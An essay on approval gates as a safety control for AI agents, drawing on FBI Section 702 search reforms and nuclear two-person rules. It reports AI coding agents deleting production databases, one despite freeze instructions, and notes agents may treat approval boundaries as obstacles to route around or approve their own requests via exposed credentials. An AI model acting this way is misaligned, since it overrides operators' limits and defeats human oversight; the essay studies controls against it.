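# Authorization friction as a safety control for autonomous AI agents

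## What an approval requirement does and what it costs

Authorization friction is the time, effort and personal exposure that an approval requirement adds before someone may act. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have long used it to guard against misuse and error. For example, an analyst needs a supervisor's signature before a search, or two officers have to agree before a weapon can be fired. Software companies now build similar requirements into AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages.

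Suppose a company has an agent clean up a database, and the agent proposes deleting a table called "orders_old". The program that runs the agent holds the command, shows it to an engineer and waits for a yes or no. This is an approval gate, a point where an action cannot go ahead until an approver says yes. Here the agent is the requester and the engineer is the approver. She can see the table's name, but she would have to find out whether the billing system still uses it every night, and that checking accounts for most of the friction.

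In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, let an AI agent run a command that deleted the platform's production database. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything a second time. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across. The agent unpacked the file into the working folder without his noticing, so the list now described the live platform. It then proposed to stop deleting items one by one and run "terraform destroy", which removes everything on the list. The proposal "looked logical" to him, and he let it run. The command removed the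 database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explained that he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the command ran without one. A prompt probably would not have saved the database. It would have shown him the same proposal he had already read and agreed with, and he did not know that the list had changed. An approval requirement pauses the agent, but the pause helps only if the approver knows, or uses the time to learn, whatever would change the answer.

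### Which actions, and which control

Few people propose requiring approval for every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The actions worth stopping for are those that are hard to undo, reach outside the agent's workspace, or could do serious harm.

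UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for programmers, matches the level of authorization to the harm an action could do. An agent may read files and edit a private copy on its own. It notifies someone when it makes a shared draft that people can still withdraw. Sending an email or publishing grades requires a person's approval of that exact act, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also proposes referring actions to a human when they are novel or the system has low confidence in them. That seems right, since nobody can judge with much certainty how harmful an unfamiliar action is.

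The consequences of a command depend on what it acts on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting the user's own job would have been trivial, but the same command might have destroyed days of work if the job belonged to a colleague.

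Four other controls often go by the name of approval, or get credit for its work.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. In April 2026, an agent working for the startup PocketOS wiped the company's live database through its hosting provider, Railway. According to the company's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had access tokens with broad permissions, and Railway's interface let a single call erase the data and the backups stored beside it without confirmation. Railway's system could verify the caller's credentials, but it did not require anyone to decide whether the deletion should happen.

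With a standing permission, a user approves a whole class of actions in advance. When Claude Code requests permission to run a project's tests, the user can answer "yes, and don't ask again." According to Anthropic's documentation, the program saves that answer as a rule for future sessions in the same code repository. The user is interrupted only once and doesn't see the later commands before they run.

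Containment puts an action out of the agent's reach, whether or not anyone would approve it. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguishes what the agent can touch from when it must ask. A rule that forbids the usual deletion command doesn't stop a script from deleting the same files, whereas a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program, limits both. Grigorev also concluded that the agent should have had no path to production at all, but he decided that containing it with separate cloud accounts was more overhead than a one-person business could justify.

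An audit means reading the log after the agent has acted. When a security alert flags odd behavior by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI uses an AI system to examine the original request, the approval decisions and the results. Its security team then reviews the analysis. An audit can find the cause and help people change the rules for next time, but a deleted database table can't be recovered unless someone kept a copy.

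### Filter, deterrent, record

Approval can protect in three ways, and they can come apart.

An approval requirement works as a filter when the approver refuses a bad request. Most people have this function in mind, and it is demanding for the approver. Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, it misjudges what a command will affect, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. They note that when an agent takes too much initiative, its action looks like reasonable problem-solving. An approver who looks only for signs of malice will approve it.

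It works as a deterrent when the requester does not ask, or asks more carefully, because asking takes work and puts the request in front of somebody else. An official tempted to look up an ex-spouse in a government database may think better of it if the form has a box for the reason. The approver in such a regime might never refuse anything, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a gate is useless. (It is also what a rubber stamp would produce.)

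It is doubtful that approval requirements deter AI agents as much as they deter people. An agent has no career to lose, and writing a justification costs it a fraction of a cent. OpenAI observes that the main Codex agent, optimized to complete the user's task, is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome", which is nearly the opposite of deterrence. Some of the effect may survive because the person who writes the agent's instructions can still feel exposed, and because designers can make refusals informative. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, for example, it tells the agent to find a safer path and not to route around the block. Whether agents comply needs to be tested.

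An approval serves as a record when it ties the decision to a named person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review as pausing the action, showing the reviewer the context, recording the decision and resuming. With a name, investigators know whom to question, and an approver who may be questioned has a reason to examine the action. Software can weaken this accountability without anyone intending it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can log each approval decision and whether it came from a user or a configuration setting. If it came from a setting, no person looked at that particular action. Codex also doesn't export these logs by default.

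The following sections group the evidence by these three functions, because an approval requirement can fail at one and still be worth having for another.

### When a gate pays for itself

The filter is the easiest of the three to quantify. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm if it goes through, and q the chance that the approver stops a harmful request. Let c be the cost of the review, and d the combined cost of delay and of good actions the approver wrongly rejects.

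Without a gate, the average loss per request is p × H. With a gate, a harmful request still slips through with probability 1 − q, so the average loss falls to p × (1 − q) × H, but every request now also costs c + d. The gate therefore pays when

p × q × H > c + d

In a hypothetical case, one request in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), a harmful request does $50,000 of damage, a review costs $1, and delay and lost work cost $10. The $10 might be $6 for waiting plus $4 for a 2% chance of refusing a good action worth $200. The gate then costs $11 per request and prevents an average of $40 in damage if the approver catches 80% of harmful requests, but only $5 if the approver catches 10%. It breaks even at a catch rate of 22% (q = 0.22). A rate near 10% is plausible, since human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default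 in Claude Code*.

By the same test, requiring approval for harmless actions is wasteful. If the worst outcome is $50 of rework, a perfect approver saves five cents per request. The benefit also depends heavily on which requests need approval. Suppose a rule could automatically pass 19 out of 20 requests without letting any harmful ones through. Among the remaining requests, p would be 0.02, and even the poor approver with q = 0.1 would save $100 per request for the same $11. No real rule sorts requests that accurately, but a designer may gain more from improving the sorting than from urging approvers to concentrate.

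*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model closely related to this test. It calculates what share a of an agent's actions should go without review, given a review cost c_r and an expected harm h from one unreviewed action. If errors don't spread, everything should be reviewed when h is greater than c_r, and nothing otherwise. But one unreviewed error can affect the next unreviewed action, so the model multiplies h by (1 + βa), where β measures how fast errors spread. The share of unreviewed actions that minimizes total cost is then (c_r − h) / (2βh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, whose expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, this share is 0.78. A person should therefore review about a fifth of the actions, even though no single action would justify the review cost on its own. The simpler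 test misses this because it considers each request separately. However, the model counts only the review cost for a reviewed action, which amounts to assuming that q = 1.

Several other things are missing from p × q × H, and they do not all push the same way.

An approval gate can deter bad requests as well as stop them. If it does, a smaller share of the requests that reach it will be bad. A test based on that share undervalues the gate because it leaves out the requests that were deterred.

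It also assumes that H is a sum of money and that losses average out. A company with $40,000 in the bank cannot average a $50,000 loss over a thousand requests, and deaths and leaked secrets have no agreed price. For harms like these, it makes more sense to rule that nobody may take the action alone, or to make the action unavailable to the agent, than to look for a value of H that gives the desired answer.

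For rare events, p is mostly a guess, and whether the gate saves more than it costs is sensitive to that guess. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, the good approver from the example saves $4, which is less than the gate costs.

The test's most serious omission is that it treats q as a fixed property of the approver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as finite, with each request using some of it up and making the person more likely to rubber-stamp. The full downside of another request therefore includes a lower q for every request after it. The same engineer could have q = 0.8 in the morning and q = 0.1 late in the afternoon, matching the two approvers in the example.

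### How agent products gate actions today

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 accepted written policies. Most products that ask for approval use some version of what Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call an approval gate. Deny rules block some actions, allow rules let others through, and a person decides the rest.

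Claude Code adds a third kind of rule, the ask rule, which makes it ask the user for approval. It checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Docker's agent software has the same three lists but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. A user might allow all commands of the version-control program git but want to be asked before "git push", which sends changes to a shared server. Claude Code would ask, but Docker's software would match the broad allow rule first and push without asking.

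In both products a program applies the rules, and nothing the model writes can override them. Instructions to the model don't guarantee compliance. According to the UT Austin lecture on authorization, an agent on the coding service Replit erased a live database in July 2025 after a user had repeatedly told it to freeze all changes. The agent had working credentials for the database.

An agent may ask a person to approve a single action or a plan. For a single action, a typical Claude Code prompt shows the command with a short description and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The second and third answers reduce later prompts. In plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, but makes no edits until the user accepts it. One decision then covers many actions, which saves review time, but the user is agreeing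 to commands that the agent has not yet written.

Permission modes set how often such questions come up. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| acceptEdits | Also edit files and run common file commands |
| plan | Read files, and run commands that a screening model passes |
| auto | Everything that the background safety checks let through |
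| dontAsk | Use pre-approved tools only; the program refuses the rest |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything |

In Codex, a sandbox setting limits what the agent can access, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for permission: before running any command outside a set of known-safe reads ("untrusted"), before acting outside the sandbox ("on-request"), or not at all ("never"). A user can therefore turn off approval requests while keeping the sandbox. Another flag removes both, and OpenAI advises against using it.

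The screening model in the table is an AI model that checks an agent's proposed actions and allows, blocks or escalates them. Wang and colleagues wrote in April that no deployed product relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but that is already out of date. According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start by default in auto mode, in which a screening model reviews actions in the user's place, on every plan. By default, auto mode blocks "terraform destroy", deployments to live systems and mass deletion of cloud storage. To lift such a block in conversation, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, but not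 as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations. Grigorev's own remedy was stricter. His agents no longer run Terraform commands, and he reads each plan and runs the destructive commands himself.

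## How new approval rules changed FBI searches of intercepted messages

Companies have required approval for AI agents' actions for only a few years, so there is still little evidence of what this achieves. The FBI has a longer record with approval rules. Between 2019 and 2024, it added a series of approval steps to its searches of intercepted messages, while Justice Department lawyers checked whether the searches were lawful.

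The FBI searches messages that the government intercepts under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each one. American phone and internet companies have to hand over the targets' messages, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the general rules once a year. When an American emails a target, the agencies collect that email too. The FBI receives only a small part of the collection, covering about 3% of the 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

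A U.S. person query is a search of these stored messages for a term that identifies an American, such as a name, phone number or email address. Permanent residents and some companies also count as U.S. persons. The search can bring up an American's private messages without a warrant, though it collects nothing new. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow enough not to pull in much else. These rules might well allow a search for someone who keeps phoning a suspected foreign spy, but they would not allow a search for everyone who visited a building in case something turns up.

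Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but as of early December surveillance under it continues because existing court authorizations run until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The search rules still apply until then because the old law still governs those authorizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

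### What went wrong before 2021

The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews the FBI's searches. For several years it found no significant problems, but from about 2016 it found a growing number of improper searches. It attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the legal standard, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

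The FBI's software made such mistakes easy. Staff often searched many databases at once, and the system included the Section 702 messages unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would overlook a threat, but it led people to search intercepted messages without intending to, or even knowing they had. The software also offered batch jobs, which ran a long list of search terms under one justification, so one mistaken justification could produce thousands of improper searches.

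Some of the searches were highly controversial politically. In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff ran batches of searches on people arrested during the previous summer's protests and civil unrest, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for suspects in the January 6 breach of the Capitol and for members of Congress. In the cases that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists, the users had no specific facts suggesting that the messages would contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, which the rules then also allowed them to search for.

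### The steps the FBI added

The FBI's first change, in 2019, was to require written reasons for searches that used a term identifying an American. The court had noted that the CIA and the National Security Agency already required them. Users had to say whether each term identified an American. If it did, the system ran the search but hid the intercepted content until the user gave a reason.

The requirement was weaker than it sounds because users could pick the reason from a drop-down list. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice counted as a statement of facts, and that autumn the FBI made users write out an explanation. Reviewers then found people using workarounds to read the results without giving one. Since September 2023, users have had to write the reason before the search runs. The FBI took four years to replace a menu choice after the search with a written explanation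 before it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's chronology.

In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its two main search systems to leave out Section 702 messages unless the user deliberately included them. In June 2021, it also began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended that rule to batches of every size.

Starting in March 2022, the Deputy Director, the FBI's second-ranking official, and a senior FBI lawyer both had to approve searches on public officials, political candidates, political organizations and the news media. Searches on religious organizations needed only a lawyer's approval.

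In June 2023, the FBI adopted tougher penalties for people who negligently ran improper searches. After a first incident, the person would lose access until they had completed more training. After a second within two years, a lawyer would have to approve all of their searches for at least two weeks. After a third, they might lose access permanently.

In April 2024, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. It requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every U.S. person query in advance, except where the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The FBI chose to let only lawyers approve. A user now fills in a form, obtains approval, and enters the approver's name and the date before the system will run the search. The act also requires the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labeled as a U.S. person query, and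 bans most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

### A fall from millions to thousands

The first five counts below appear in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's review, and the last comes from ODNI. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | U.S. person queries by the FBI | Main steps added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None (written reasons since 2019) |
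| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Exclusion by default; lawyers approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy Director approves sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for negligence; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every U.S. person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | None |

It is tempting to read this table as proof that approval stops people from asking. Some of the fall has other causes.

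The 2021 figure is a poor starting point because early that year FBI staff ran enormous batches of searches for one investigation, into foreign hackers trying to compromise US infrastructure. Those batches account for the vast majority of the increase over 2020. Searches still fell by 86% from 2020 to 2022.

The way the FBI counts batches also exaggerates the fall. ODNI explains that if any term in a batch relates to an American, the FBI's systems count every search in the batch as a U.S. person query. A batch with one American and 49 foreigners therefore adds 50 to the total. When staff stopped running batches, the total could drop by far more than the number of Americans in them.

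Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring warrants, reports that the FBI also changed its counting method by no longer counting repeated searches for the same term. This change matters less. For 2022, the old method gave about 200,000 searches and the new one gave 119,383. The table's 2021 figure is also lower than the 3.4 million the government first published, so the table seems to use the new method for both years.

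Much of the early drop in searches probably came from the new default. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change with a three-month period earlier in 2021 and found a "precipitous decline", for which it saw no other apparent explanation. The earlier period may have included some of the hacking batches, which would make the decline look larger. The lawyers' approval of large batches, which began the same summer, must have contributed too. But accidental searches of intercepted messages ended without an approver having to refuse them, because users now had to choose to include the messages.

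People who run AI agents can set the same default by denying agents access to live systems unless someone deliberately grants it for a particular task.

The fall from 57,094 to 5,518 U.S. person queries is weaker evidence for case-by-case approval than it seems, because much of the fall came before Congress imposed that requirement. The reporting year began on December 1, 2023, and the act took effect 141 days later, on April 20, 2024. At the previous year's average pace, FBI staff would have run about 22,000 queries in those 141 days, but they ran only 5,518 in the entire year. Even if they ran all of those before April 20, the pace had already dropped by about three quarters.

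The FBI introduced its penalties in June 2023 and extended the requirement for lawyers' approval to all batch jobs in September. That month it also removed Section 702 messages from one of its two main search systems, the one staff had used for large batches. Batch jobs had already fallen from 33 in the spring of 2023 to 11 in the summer, and there was only one in the six months from September. FBI witnesses credited the approval rule with at least some of this decline, but the loss of a convenient tool may have contributed as much. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform separately because so many had been introduced within a few years.

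The recent totals are also incomplete, because FBI staff could look up Americans through a filter tool that the system did not record as a search. As Just Security points out, the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown, but unrecorded filtering would have to be very common to explain a fall this large.

The FBI gave no reason for the 2025 rise in its letter to Congress, and a spokesperson declined to comment, according to The Record. The rise may mean little, because the FBI ran 3,486 approved searches through the batch tool that year, and one or two large batches could explain an increase of 1,895.

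### Fewer violations, and a different kind

Compliance improved as the number of searches fell. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of the 2,159 searches they examined from April 2020 to March 2021 met the legal standard. In a second audit, 96% of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022 met it. The National Security Division then reviewed 9,089 U.S. person queries from the year after the 2024 act and found that 98.6% were compliant.

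The two internal audits measured only whether searches met the legal standard, and they included searches of messages collected under other parts of the surveillance law. The 98.6% rate also takes into account procedural failures, such as searching without approval. On the legal standard alone, the rate was 99.3%. The larger improvement, from 82% to 96%, came before the FBI required approval for individual searches, except for sensitive ones, which needed it in the last few weeks of the second audit's period. By then the FBI had changed the default, put lawyers in charge of large batches, and begun issuing new guidance.

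The share of searches that failed the standard also fell in the National Security Division's reviews, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% after the act. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes that written reasons helped by making people think about the standard before they searched.

Of the 9,089 searches, 68 failed the legal standard. In 37 of them, the user mistyped the search term. A misspelled name counts as a violation because there are no facts to justify searching for whoever it belongs to. In another 12, the user got approval for a search with limits, such as a particular type of case, but then left the limits out. One user searched for an overly broad variation of an approved term. The remaining 18 failed because the user lacked the facts to justify them or, in one case, used the wrong search syntax.

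A more careful lawyer could have prevented few of the first 50 cases. The approval form and the search system are separate, so a user can get approval for one search and type in another. This is a problem of binding, which means ensuring that the action carried out is exactly the one approved.

The other 59 violations were procedural. In 49 of them, the user had not obtained a lawyer's approval, and 23 of those occurred in the first two months, while people were still learning the rule. Seven more came from a single request for searches related to the news media. The user correctly wrote on the form that the searches needed the Deputy Director's approval, and sent it to a lawyer. The lawyer approved the form without reminding the user about the Deputy Director, and the user ran the searches without that approval. Adding an approver helps only if someone makes sure the request reaches them.

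A search can also bypass the approval requirement entirely, because the requirement applies only if the user labels the search as a U.S. person query. Reviewers checked more than 11,000 searches that users had labeled as not concerning Americans and found that only 66 (0.6%) did. One person following outdated guidance ran 37 of those. The 98.6% figure excludes all 66, and most of the people who ran them had not asked a lawyer.

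### Few refusals

The requirement for the Deputy Director's approval seems to have stopped very few searches. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had turned down several sensitive requests, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI keeps no record of the requests he refused, so both accounts rely on memory.

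Counting refusals understates what he did, however. He asked for briefings and sent some requests back for narrowing, so a request might survive in a less intrusive form. None of the 1,075 searches that users labeled as sensitive in the year after the act failed the legal standard. (Many of them did not need his approval, because the FBI also uses the label for other delicate matters.)

The lawyers who approve ordinary U.S. person queries are harder to judge because auditors see only the searches that went ahead. The share of requests that are bad and still get through, p × (1 − q) in the earlier cost test, can fall because lawyers stop more bad requests or because people make fewer. If people had still been making bad requests at the 2021 rate of 9.4%, lawyers would have had to refuse almost 900 requests in a year to leave only 68 bad searches among 9,089. None of the witnesses described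 refusals near that scale, and several said the process worked smoothly. It seems more likely that staff had learned the standard or stopped asking in doubtful cases.

Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that people might not ask for approval to search because they have to write a justification, complete a long form and find a lawyer, and may later have to answer questions from two separate teams of auditors. Witnesses also said that many searches find nothing. Some thought their colleagues were deciding that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". ODNI also attributes the low numbers partly to "individual caution".

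The approval also creates a record, and some staff value the protection it gives them. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those on foreigners. Its agents and analysts said they appreciated the "top cover". Approval reduced the personal risk of a search because someone else had shared the decision. The lawyers there did not find the work unreasonable.

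### Searches that nobody runs

The most obvious drawback is delay. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that sensitive requests could wait weeks or months for the Deputy Director's approval. Some of them thought the wait was reasonable for a search on a politician or a journalist. Ordinary U.S. person queries moved faster. FBI witnesses generally said that lawyers handled them promptly, although some wanted experienced supervisors to share the work.

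Fear of being investigated may do more harm. Staff use the term "FISA jail" for what happens to people who run improper searches. Penalties have been rare. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new rules and found six employees negligent. All six lost access and had to retrain, and none had a second incident. But an employee could wait months for a decision, and the FBI could suspend their access in the meantime. An employee who expects to be investigated over a typing error has reason to be cautious, even if the investigation is almost certain to clear them.

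Several officials at the FBI and the National Security Division were highly concerned that staff were no longer running searches they should run, and that the FBI could miss a serious threat. The evidence for this is second-hand. The users whom the DOJ Office of the Inspector General interviewed had heard about this reluctance from colleagues, but none admitted to being reluctant themselves. The lack of admissions is only weak evidence against the officials' concern, because few people would want to tell an inspector that they avoid part of their job for fear of inspectors.

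About 3.1% of the searches reviewed in 2022 failed the legal standard. If that sample was typical, around 3,700 of that year's 119,383 searches failed it. By 2024 the annual total had fallen by almost 114,000. By this rough estimate, at least 96% of the searches no longer being run would have met the standard.

This doesn't show that the FBI needed the searches that disappeared. Many may have been pointless, and because of how the FBI counts batches, some did not concern Americans at all. A privacy advocate could fairly call the disappearance of 100,000 lawful but unnecessary searches a success. The surveillance court took a similar view in 2024, writing that the decline alone showed the FBI's practices to be less intrusive. But the figures do rule out the idea that the friction removed only unlawful searches.

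Some of the missing searches would have helped the Americans they concerned. In 2025 the FBI used an estimated 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned, such as a possible target of a foreign cyberattack. ODNI notes that a search can also clear someone who shares a name and travel pattern with a terrorist. An agent who skips that search to avoid the paperwork may investigate an innocent person for longer.

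Nobody has established how many useful searches the FBI has lost. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* summarizes a 2026 report by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The staff inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but were also concerned that agents had become reluctant to run proper ones. Both are probably true. One way to measure the loss would be to sample closed investigations, ask experienced analysts which searches they would have run, and then run them. This would be slow and would intrude on some people's privacy, but without something like it the FBI can't know whether the rules create too much friction or too little.

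Critics of the program propose having a judge decide whether to allow a search. Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would remove the motive for excessive caution, because an agent with a weak case would only have the application denied. The point about penalties is a good one, since an agent can now get a lawyer's approval and still be investigated if auditors later disagree. But a warrant application would probably take more work than the current form, so it might reassure agents who fear discipline while discouraging those who are put off by paperwork. The courts may settle the matter first. In February 2025 a federal district court held that such searches need a warrant unless an established exception applies, and the case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

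As a gentler approach, the FBI's internal auditors built a training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why. Some witnesses worried that users would abandon a proper search if the tool rated it as high risk, instead of fixing the wording or asking a lawyer. Almost all of them preferred a practice environment where people could make mistakes without anyone reporting them to the court, but the FBI's main search system is too old to support one.

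## Requiring two people to agree

Under dual control, an action needs two people. A bank might give each of two employees half of a vault's combination, so that neither can open it alone. The FBI requires two approvals for a search on a journalist, but one user ran seven such searches with only a lawyer's approval. A system with dual control would have blocked those searches.

Under dual control, neither person can take the action without the other's agreement. Two signatures in sequence often don't meet this requirement, because the first signer may only be recommending the action to a boss who could have ordered it anyway. Having a second person confirm the first one's identity doesn't meet it either. A bank clerk who checks a passport can turn away an impostor, but has no say in how the real customer spends the money. Even the approval gate in the earlier database example isn't dual control,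 because the engineer who can stop the agent from deleting "orders_old" could also delete the table herself.

### Nuclear weapons

The US military applies dual control most strictly to nuclear weapons. Its two-person rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they come near a nuclear weapon or its controls (Blair, 2015). To launch a Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in an underground silo, two officers in a bunker turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

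The rule guards against an officer who is malicious, unstable or mistaken, but it also adds a way for the weapon to fail when a legitimate order arrives. In *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1992) calls this the always/never problem, because nuclear weapons should always work when legitimately ordered and never otherwise. If each officer has a 2% chance of being unable or unwilling to turn the key, a crew that needs both will fail almost 4% of the time (1 − 0.98² = 3.96%).

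Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. The crew cannot use the weapon until a higher headquarters sends the code, so its use requires agreement from headquarters as well as from the two people in the room. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, when many of its weapons sat on allied bases in Europe with only a few American guards.

Many commanders disliked them because a Soviet attack might destroy the headquarters or cut its communications, leaving crews with working missiles and no code. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, worried much less about unauthorized launches than about safeguards interfering with wartime orders. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argues more broadly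 that the perceived need for usable weapons overrode concern for their safety.

A US president's order to launch a nuclear strike is valid without another official's approval. The president reads out a code from a card, and officers at the Pentagon check that it matches to confirm who is giving the order. An officer may refuse an order that is clearly illegal, and many people have to cooperate to carry out a launch. Not requiring a second approver favors "always" being able to launch, since that person might be dead or unreachable when missiles are minutes away, but it leaves the most consequential decision in the system to one person.

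### The lock set to zeros

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman launch officer, according to the National Park Service. He later became a prominent critic of how the United States controlled its nuclear weapons. In 2004 he wrote that the Strategic Air Command had installed the coded locks on Minuteman missiles but set every one to 00000000, and that the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digits had been dialed in accidentally. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

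The Air Force denied the story. It told the House Armed Services Committee in a written answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own technical manuals. The 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code in wartime, although that wording alone might allow for one. The crew only had to turn a switch. A step for dialing in an unlock code first appeared in the manual dated March 1978. The Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977 also describes a plan to remove the launch enable code from the bunkers, which implies that the crews had it until then.

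These documents strongly support Blair's main claim that crews needed no code from outside the bunker before 1977. The denial may be defensible if eight zeros don't count as a code, but in that case the missiles effectively had no lock. Blair's account of the motive, that the Strategic Air Command chose zeros to get around the safeguard, depends more on his word. He could not have seen the original decision, because he joined the Air Force a decade after the first Minuteman missiles went on alert.

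Even with the launch code set to zeros, two officers still had to turn their keys, but headquarters lacked the control it was supposed to have over the crew. The control within the crew was also weaker than it looked, because officers often broke the two-person rule by sleeping during their shifts, and the Air Force knowingly let them.

The fix came from an effort to save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. To make this safe, it replaced the panels in the bunkers and stopped keeping the code there. From 1977 the code came with the launch order, so an officer awake alone could no longer enable the missiles.

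A lock of this kind needs upkeep. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force changes the Minuteman launch codes every year, which can take up to 20 hours at a launch site. But a lock can still protect the codes when the people guarding them fail. The magazine's *ICBM Procedural Violation* reports that crew members at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep when they were supposed to be watching a container of missile codes. Investigators concluded that nobody had compromised the codes, which had stayed in locked containers.

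An AI agent's approval system can have the same flaw as the Minuteman panel. If the agent can read the file that stores the approver's password, it can approve its own requests, however strict the written policy looks.

### The British double lock

Britain uses two approvers for a more routine decision. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications or hack their devices. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the warrant before anyone can use it (in urgent cases, the judge decides afterwards). This is known as the double lock. For some police hacking, a chief officer takes the minister's place.

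In law this is dual control, because neither the minister nor the judicial commissioner can put an ordinary warrant into effect alone. But their decisions are not independent. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles that courts apply when they review government decisions. The commissioner therefore starts from a warrant the minister has already approved, whereas a judge considering the case afresh might ask whether the surveillance is a good idea.

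Commissioners very rarely refuse applications. In 2024, they refused one of the 3,059 warrants for targeted interception they considered, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the office that supports the commissioners and inspects the agencies. They refused eight of the 3,036 warrants for hacking particular devices or networks, and 13 applications across all the powers they review. They also refused few in 2023 and in earlier years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

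Like the FBI's Deputy Director, the commissioners do more than refuse applications. In 93 cases in 2024, they asked for clarification before deciding. Most of those applicants supplied enough information or revised the application, and the commissioner then approved it. The second lock therefore visibly affected seven times as many applications as it stopped, but still only around 1% of those that commissioners could refuse.

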